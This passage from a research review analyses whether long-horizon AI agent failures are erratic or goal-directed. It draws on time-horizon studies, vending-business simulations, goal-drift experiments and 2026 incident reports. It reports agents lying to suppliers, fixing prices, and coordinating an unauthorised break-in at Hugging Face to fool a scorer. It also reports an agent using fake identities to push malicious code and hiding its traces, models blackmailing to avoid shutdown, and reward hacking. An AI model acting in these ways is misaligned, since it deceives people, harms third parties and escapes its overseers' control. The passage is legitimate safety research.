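In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't rule this out. The same curve could even come from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. Repeated runs can help separate the possibilities. If the hazard rate is constant, two one-hour runs are as risky as one two-hour run, so the chance that both succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. In the table, the chance that both succeed is 81% for the easier kind and 1% for the harder kind, which average 41%, as predicted.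 If the hazard rate fell during a task, one two-hour run would be safer than two one-hour runs.

Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard rate for any model. For the five most capable models in the older release, including Claude Opus 4.5, the results pointed to a rising rate. Results from the newer release were less clear. They pointed to a rising rate for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test with runs from different batches, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times came from timed attempts.

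The test assumes that a long task is like a short task that lasts longer, and METR's data can't confirm this. The hazard rate could seem to rise because early mistakes cause later ones, or because longer tasks are harder per minute. To find out which, Zhao recommends repeatedly running the same task at several lengths. This would also let researchers insert errors, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. Zhao mentions experiments by Hou and colleagues (2025) and Serval (2026) that also study errors within a task directly.

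The wide gap for Opus 4.5 therefore probably reflects differences between tasks more than the agent getting safer as it works. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that human time poorly predicts difficulty in part of METR's suite. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. In that range, a small change in success rate can move the 80% horizon a lot.

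In another result that Zhao cites, METR found that repeated runs of the same AI on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The researchers would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure on METR's tasks is therefore consistent in the pass/fail sense, though runs that all fail may go wrong in different ways.

### Lost instructions and early choices

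The programmer who described a coding agent losing track of a feature thinks that error-incoherence mixes together three kinds of failure, each with a different remedy:

- The agent reads something important early on, but it no longer influences the agent's behavior thousands of tokens later. Repeating the information just before the decision should prevent the mistake.
- The agent never finds out about a danger, although one command or question would have revealed it. Prompting the agent to look for more information should help.
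- The agent has all the relevant information and does something harmful anyway, perhaps because its training didn't cover the situation or gave it conflicting principles. This would explain any failures that remain after the other two remedies.

The programmer predicts that forgotten information causes most of the inconsistency and becomes more common in longer runs, while the other two kinds of failure stay about as common. If so, developers should focus on reminding agents and teaching them to investigate before they act. The proposal is useful because trying these remedies would also test the prediction, but the programmer hasn't tried them.

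The tests would need controls. A reminder just before a dangerous step signals that the step is important, so it might help even if the agent hadn't forgotten anything. Repeating irrelevant information at the same point would test whether an interruption alone helps. The three kinds of failure also don't always count as variance, since an agent that never checks for backups will make the same mistake in every run.

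*A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability* offers another explanation for why runs diverge. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against relying heavily on language models for writing, and the post contains no experiments. It starts from the fact that most instructions allow many behaviors. "Clean up the customer database", for example, could mean correcting addresses or deleting old accounts. An agent's early choices change the files and results it sees later, so two runs can end up in very different situations. Tools add further differences, because a search may return results in another order or a website may fail to respond.

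The post predicts that vague instructions will make outcomes less consistent, especially in long runs. Very strict instructions could do the same if the model can only just follow them. To test this, the post proposes running a task repeatedly and measuring instability, which is how often the outcome differs from the most common one. On a pass/fail task, an agent that succeeds in 99% of runs would have an instability of 0.01 but an error-incoherence of 0.99. Instability is closer to what a customer would mean by an unreliable agent. But it would also be 0.01 for an agent that fails in 99% of runs, so it needs to be reported with the success rate.

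### Correcting mistakes before they become permanent

Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging many answers reduces error-incoherence, and they expect other kinds of error correction to do the same. The toy model suggests that correction during a run can have the opposite effect. Suppose the walker has the same push and nudges as in the table, but at each step also undoes a tenth of its current distance from the mark. Bias² then levels off at 1 and variance at about 5.3. After 1,000 steps, correction has reduced the total error from 11,000 to about 6 but raised error-incoherence from 0.09 to 0.84.

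Corrections keep the walker near the mark only if it knows where the mark is. If it were wrong about its position, the same corrections would keep it in the wrong place. Similarly, better self-correction makes an agent more reliable at pursuing whatever goal it actually has, including a wrong one.

Real agents also make mistakes when they check their work. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running totals at every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Removing older turns from the context worked better because it removed past mistakes. That is easy when the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent on a long project may need an instruction from the first hour.

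Agents correct themselves more easily when they get feedback from their environment about what went wrong. METR's researchers read failed runs of an older GPT-4 model and a newer model, and found the newer one markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

Retrying a whole task works well if failures do no lasting harm. A job of 100 steps, with a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake at each step, succeeds 37% of the time on a single attempt. If someone can recognise a successful result and completely undo a failed attempt, allowing up to five independent attempts raises the chance of success to 90%.

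Now suppose that one in ten failed attempts does permanent damage, at which point the company stops. With up to five attempts, the company then gets the job done only 80% of the time. That is still more often than with a single attempt, but the chance of permanent damage rises from 6% to 14%.

Checking is therefore most valuable just before an action that can't be undone. The rejected LessWrong post suggests comparing several plans or code changes before carrying one out, and pausing or asking for clarification if they disagree. For the customer records, the agent could build the new database beside the old one, and a separate program could count the records before anyone deletes the original. This check would catch both an agent that lost a different third of the records on every attempt and one that dropped the same third every time to keep its error count low. It would not help if the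 second agent could also change the counting program.

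## How agents break down in long simulated tasks

An agent's final result rarely shows whether it became erratic or steadily pursued the wrong goal. Several research teams have therefore given agents long simulated jobs and examined their actions along the way. Older models often broke down over small misunderstandings. Newer models earn much more, but some lie and fix prices to do it.

### Running a vending machine

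In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, founders of the AI testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices and sends a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week.

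None of these tasks is difficult, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. It ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes. Its score is its net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did it once:

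| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but in at least one run it sold nothing. Net worth only partly reflects such collapses, because an agent that sold nothing for 12 days would still have $476, more than o3-mini had at the end of its worst run. The researchers expect people's results to vary much less than the models' do. This is plausible, but their evidence is one person's run and that person's opinion that bankruptcy was very unlikely.

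### One misunderstanding, many reactions

The failures usually began in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and when that morning came, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It told the second agent to stock the machine, got an error message, and set about solving a problem that would have gone away by itself. What happened next depended on the model:

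- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI.
- o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and didn't make another working call for the remaining 1,300 or so messages.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that it was down to its last few dollars, with about half of its starting money left.
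- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action every day. The deadline it gave shrank from 30 days to one second.

Sonnet also reacted differently from one run to the next. In another poor run, it blamed the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new one.

Some of these runs pursued a steady aim based on a false belief once they had gone wrong, even though the spread in results looks like erratic failure. Haiku kept demanding its refund, and Sonnet kept insisting that the business was dead and that only the police could deal with it.

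The original misunderstanding was also systematic, since it occurred repeatedly across runs and in several models. Repeating the test with the goods delivered before the agent's day begins would show how much of the spread comes from this one mistake. The breakdowns weren't always permanent. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, spent hundreds of messages doing little, then noticed the date on an old email and started selling again.

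### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents broke down when their 30,000-token memory filled up. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point, while Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. The researchers concluded that the growing length of the input can't fully explain the breakdowns.

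The low correlation can't rule out a connection between full memories and breakdowns, because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days but took 111 days to fill its memory. Without that model, the published figures give a correlation of 0.81. Even this higher correlation wouldn't prove that full memories cause breakdowns, since an agent that uses few messages per simulated day will reach both points later.

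Changing the memory size is a better test. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, so lack of space was probably not its main problem. Forgetting could still matter, because a full memory loses its oldest messages one at a time, and an important one may not disappear until weeks later.

### Newer models and dishonest profits

Vending-Bench 2 extends the job to a full year. It adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent and deliveries that arrive late, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, and the main score is an average over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 led with an average final balance of $11,182.

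Such an average can't show whether newer models still break down. If one of the five runs had ended with nothing, the other four could have produced the same average with about $14,000 each. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending test, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

Even the best model's balance falls consistently far short of what a good strategy would earn, which Andon Labs estimates at about $63,000 in the year. Opus 5's average misses that target by about $52,000. Even if its runs typically landed $5,000 from their average, variance would make up less than 1% of its squared error. The rest would be bias, but this bias is a lack of business skill and doesn't suggest a wrong goal.

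Reports on how the newer models made their money are more worrying. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had been buying from competitors. The lie got it a 40% discount. In a version called Arena, where several agents compete and can email each other, Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals to agree on prices.

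In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors in a simulated vending contest and then undercut it. TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), reports that all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Both steps served the same aim, although making an agreement and immediately breaking it may look inconsistent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the average of $11,182 as Opus 5's result in this contest, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the solo test and reports about $7,400 for Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5 in the contest.

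Such tactics declined with Opus 4.8 but returned with Claude Fable 5, the next model that Andon Labs wrote about. According to the company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models did, and the company found none of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

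If those 12 runs were all repeats of one task, with honest competition as the target, three would count as successes. Error-incoherence would then be 0.25, and most of the error would be bias. However, nothing suggests that the agents had secretly replaced their assigned goal. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test's design, notes that the instructions stress profit and leave every decision to the agent. The score is based on money, not honesty, so these failures are closer to goal misspecification.

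### Variance between tasks and variance between runs

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied more tasks with fewer repeats. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted every task three times with each of two agent designs, producing 23,392 completed runs.

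With the simpler design, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Agents doing software work completed 90% of it, weighted by importance, on the shortest tasks but only 44% on the longest. For document processing, the figure fell only from 74% to 71%. Many documents that take a person an hour to process take an agent only a few actions. The second design let agents keep notes, which didn't clearly help any of the models on long tasks and made six of them worse.

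The study also introduces a "variance amplification factor", which is the variance in a model's per-task success rates on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones. A factor above 1 means that success rates differ more among long tasks than among short ones. The four best models on long tasks had factors between 2.37 and 2.60, and the other six had factors of 1.26 or less.

Khanal and colleagues describe their factor as a measure of "run-to-run variability", but it measures how much success rates vary between tasks. The variance in error-incoherence comes from repeating the same task. Suppose an agent repeatedly attempts ten tasks. If it always completes five and never completes the others, its success rates vary as much as possible between tasks, but nothing changes between runs. If it completes each task half the time, every task has the same success rate, but the runs are as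 unpredictable as possible.

For a given success rate, more variance between tasks actually means lower error-incoherence, because the failures are concentrated on particular tasks.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high factor is a sign of capability. This is nearly a matter of arithmetic. If *a* is the average success rate, the variance between tasks can't exceed *a*(1 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 50%. Dividing this limit for the longer tasks by the limit for the shorter ones comes close to the published factors:

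| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Published factor | Factor from success rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Strong models have higher factors than weak models because their success rates fall towards 50% instead of zero. The factor adds little information beyond the success rates, and it can't show whether long tasks make an agent more erratic.

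The researchers also tried to detect "meltdowns" automatically by looking for a disorderly mixture of tools. This method flagged DeepSeek V3 in 19% of its longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, but no other model in more than 4%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control.

The alarm may be picking up ordinary work rather than breakdowns. At the chosen settings, it goes off when an agent's last five actions include at least four different tools and the mix of tools has become more varied. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests has already used four. But an agent stuck on one action, like o3-mini with its vending machine, would never set it off.

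### Repeating the same task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured variation between runs directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave 15 models 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from a test called τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They calculated consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed.

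Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models may vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Another possible reason is that their measure gives a perfect consistency score to a model that fails every run. Models that succeed in 10% and 90% of runs both score 0.64, although their error-incoherence would be 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

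This may also explain why harder GAIA tasks made some models more consistent and others less so. If a strong model's success rate on a task falls from 95% to 60%, its consistency falls from 0.81 to 0.04. If a weak model's success rate falls from 40% to 5%, its consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.81.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but to take them in a different order. This is often harmless, but an agent that deletes customer records before copying them will do much more damage than one that copies them first.

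### Drifting away from a goal

Goal drift is a gradual departure, during a single run, from the goal the agent was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. They told the agent to maximise profits in some runs, and in others to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent it emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from investors about poor returns. The messages never directly told the agent to change its goal.

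Each run's drift score was its difference from a run without any pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. Each experiment was repeated with 20 random seeds.

With brief instructions, every model drifted in the direction of the pressure, whichever goal it started with. Scores were 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. Much firmer instructions greatly reduced the drift.

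Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profits temporarily, as a means to cutting emissions later, and then to switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Replacing the profit phase with equally long filler text produced much less drift, so length alone didn't seem to be the cause. The researchers suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

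The score can make purely random variation look like slight drift away from the goal, because it is 0 rather than negative when an agent does better under pressure than without it. If half of an agent's runs are 10 percentage points above the comparison and half are 10 points below, the agent hasn't drifted on average, but its score is 0.05. Random variation couldn't account for scores as high as 0.93, however.

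*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None drifted noticeably under 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted reliably in every version of the trading experiment. Results often differed greatly between runs, and most models drifted more after a 32-step temporary phase than after a 16-step one. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in order, most models recovered well.

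Some of this drift looks more like unfinished work than a new goal. Several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. In the 2025 experiments, too, agents drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks. But when Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of a run, GPT-4o mini usually named one close to the competing goal.

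### When drift counts as bias

Whether drift counts as bias or variance depends on where the runs end up. Suppose a fund should hold half of its money in low-emission companies. If every run ends with 80% in those companies, the runs agree but their average is wrong, so all of the error is bias. If half of the runs end with 80% and the other half with 20%, the average is right, so all of the error is variance, even though each run still misses the target by 30 percentage points.

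In the experiments, the agent was supposed to hold only one kind of stock, so it could drift in only one direction. Any drift would therefore produce some bias, while variance could appear only if some runs drifted further than others.

A test by Menon and colleagues shows that an agent can vary between runs and still have a clear aim in each one. Halfway through a run, the researchers changed the agent's instructions from maximising profits to minimising emissions. The agents almost always pursued one of the two goals fully and rarely mixed them. If a model switched goals in half of its runs, its error-incoherence would be 0.5, even though it had a clear aim in every run.

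*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes how software that summarises an agent's history to save space can drop safety rules that haven't come up for a while. The resulting mistakes may be the same in every run if the software always drops the same rule, but they will vary if it drops different rules.

### Erratic, systematic or unclear

The best evidence for erratic failure is that the same model made a profit running a vending business in one simulation and abandoned the business in another. The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured is further evidence, since many failures don't happen again when the agent retries the task. But an unpredictable failure can still be goal-directed, as Haiku's campaign for a refund was.

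The misread delivery dates, the drift towards whichever goal the messages favoured, and Fable 5's price-fixing were all systematic. The delivery mistake was only a misunderstanding. The price-fixing is the closest of the three to the failure in the catastrophe argument, because the agent competently pursued an objective that left out something people care about.

The variance amplification factor, the meltdown alarm and the average balances can't settle whether agents' failures become more erratic or more goal-directed as tasks get longer. A better experiment would repeat one long job many times, record where each run ended, and have someone who doesn't know the result judge what the agent was trying to do at each stage.

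## Agents that pursued unauthorised aims over long runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents took part over several days, and investigators later read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The attack is the best evidence so far that agents on long tasks can steadily pursue an aim that nobody authorised. To test the idea that failures are erratic against this case, we need to know whether each run had a purpose, how many runs went wrong, and whether those runs had the same aim.

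### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden inside the software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

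Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened:

1. Many agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents that ran into this began looking for ways to cheat.
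2. On 8 July, one agent noticed that others were using the same internal software store, and left a message there asking for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they got each flag, so they started looking for ways to fool it.
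4. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the internet. The agents hoped that the company's private data would show them how the scorer worked. When the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers the next day, hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the scorer the agents were trying to fool, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated. Like the vending machine agent that reported a cybercrime to the FBI, they acted persistently on a false belief, but they also spread it to one another.

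### What the agents were trying to do

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Of these, 97 aimed to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 aimed to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents. About 60 mainly aimed to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly aimed to find solutions or records.

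OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. METR's explanation better fits the fact that many agents were already sure their tasks had no legitimate solution. But METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

Some agents kept to the same aim for a long time. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. It had them try to replace the target software, alter the records of their actions and interfere with the grading. These attempts all served the same aim, which had passed from one run to the next through the notes.

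The agents' aim was steady, but they were much less orderly in carrying out their plans. They set off false alarms, got into conflicts and accidentally impersonated each other. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Several seem to have crashed their own runs. By 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much their cooperation had helped.

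METR found that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unauthorised. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were attacking too. Another refused to join in. A third took part in the agents' wider hacking but vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because that would be social engineering.

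These scruples varied from run to run, but no agent warned a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

METR's investigation had two important limits. First, it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. Sol had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This could make the agents' motives look better, or their cooperation more impressive, than they were. Second, most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so they show little about how other agents behaved.

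### Whether 700 agents are 700 observations

The share of agents that went wrong depends on which agents we count. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. If staying out counts as success, their success rate was below 10%. By the pass/fail arithmetic, their error-incoherence was therefore below 0.1, so nearly all of the error was bias.

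The exact number of agents that OpenAI launched isn't public. If it was 20,000, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the total, and error-incoherence could be as high as 0.965. The same attack can therefore look like almost pure bias or almost pure variance, depending on whether we include agents that never saw the messages.

The agents also influenced one another. On 11 July, the share of active board members taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information a group like this provides. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is *ρ*, then *n* agents tell us as much about the underlying rate as this number of independent ones:

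*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The 533 agents are equivalent to about 84 independent observations if the correlation between them is 0.01, and to about 10 if it is 0.1. Nobody has estimated the real correlation, but it was probably high, since the agents were reading each other's messages and about 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal research model. As evidence of whether another test would lead to a similar attack, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700.

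Some parts of the behavior arose more than once. OpenAI reports that agents began leaving each other notes in the software store during training in May. On 8 July, they created two message boards, and METR found that the agent that set up the main one didn't know about the other.

Even these cases aren't fully independent, because the model that drove the attack had trained while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software gained access to the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. A habit learned this way counts as bias under Hägele and colleagues' definition.

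The runs therefore shared an aim partly because of their training and impossible tasks, and partly because they could communicate. Repeating a task 30 times in isolation, as Hägele and colleagues did, could show the effect of training but not of messages between runs.

### Impossible tasks and longer runs

The misconduct was concentrated on unsolved tasks. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

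OpenAI also varied how much reasoning the agents could do. The longer it let them work, the more likely they were to probe their environment and join the message board.

One reason may be that they had more time to find it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per hour of discovering the board and always misbehaves once it does. The chance that it has misbehaved is 10% after 10 hours and 52% after 72 hours. Its error-incoherence on a single pass/fail task falls from 0.90 to 0.48. In this example, longer runs make failure more consistent, the reverse of what Hägele and colleagues found, even though the agent hasn't changed.

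### Repeated tests by the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered another case on 28 July 2026. It had been running tests in which agents attacked a simulated computer network. It had given them access to the real internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

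Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

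The agent in that run clearly had a purpose, but the ten runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The agents all aimed to complete the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. However, AISI saw similar behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

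According to AISI, the evidence so far is mixed on whether the agents knew that their targets were real. An agent that took the maintainer for a character in the test would be making a factual mistake, much like the vending machine agents that misread delivery dates. The instructions also left room for confusion because, as OpenAI points out, AISI didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

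AISI later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, in a full simulation. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With the hacking filters off, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

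These results are in some tension with OpenAI's statement in Astra's system card that the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the same document describes outside tests in which Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without approval.

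AISI's percentages cover only completed attacks, so part of the difference between Astra and Sol could come from skill. For example, if both models started an attack in 40% of runs, these figures would mean that Astra completed 73% of its attempts and Sol 16%. To find out whether Astra is more willing to attack, we would need to compare how often the two models try.

### An earlier experiment with blackmail

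Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied harmful conduct under more controlled conditions in *Agentic Misalignment*. In their best-known experiment, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a control version, with no threat to replace the model and no conflict between its goal and the company's plans, no model used blackmail.

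One objection is that the scenario was contrived, since the researchers put the threat and the means of blackmail close together and deliberately left the model few other options. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

Nobody designed the July incidents to provoke an attack, so this objection applies less to them. They still happened in unusual conditions, with impossible or misconfigured tasks and some safeguards switched off.

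The table shows what error-incoherence would be if the runs in each row were repeats of one pass/fail task, which the agent passes by avoiding the misconduct. AISI's live-internet test had two versions, so its figures are upper limits.

| Test | Runs with misconduct | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, live-internet test | 1 of 35 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 0.94 |
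| Mythos 5, live-internet test | 9 of 43 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 80% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 0.04 |

Astra's figure would be 0.71 whether its attacks were careful campaigns or random blunders.

### When cheating counts as success

Cheating can also go unmeasured. If the grader accepts a dishonest solution, it records no error, so there is nothing to divide into bias and variance.

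In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR didn't consider these figures robust. But the scoring rule could hardly have changed the estimate more than twentyfold unless Sol cheated often on long tasks. This suggests systematic reward hacking, though it doesn't show whether Sol would cheat on the same tasks every time.

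AISI found a lower rate of cheating in its own hacking tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went out of bounds to achieve the task's goal. Every model it tested cheated at least sometimes, and the models often didn't admit it afterwards.

These overall rates don't show whether a model cheated occasionally on every task or constantly on a few. At OpenAI, though, the models' misconduct was concentrated on tasks that no model could solve.

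### Whether the agents had goals of their own

A common reply is that these agents were just too eager to complete their assigned tasks. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way that nobody wanted.

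Much of the evidence supports this reply. Almost all of the agents that METR classified were seeking something that might help with the test. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when other agents found no connection to its target, although its transcript ended soon afterwards. Agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about deceiving people.

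After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. A model with a strong goal of its own might be harder to restrain, but it could also choose to behave well when it saw that the rules were strict.

The agents were pursuing a passing score rather than the assigned task, which is why OpenAI calls the behavior reward hacking. Under their instructions, only the specified weakness counted, and many agents spent days trying to make it look as if they had obeyed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

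Some agents also did things that couldn't improve their own scores. Several ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own task but might help the rest of the group. One with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to make the sacrifice.

Helping the group looks more like a separate goal, although more ordinary explanations are possible. Many of these agents thought they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and the agents may have treated messages on the board as legitimate instructions. Some agents still put their own task first. For example, the agent that had proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the risk of failing its task was too high.

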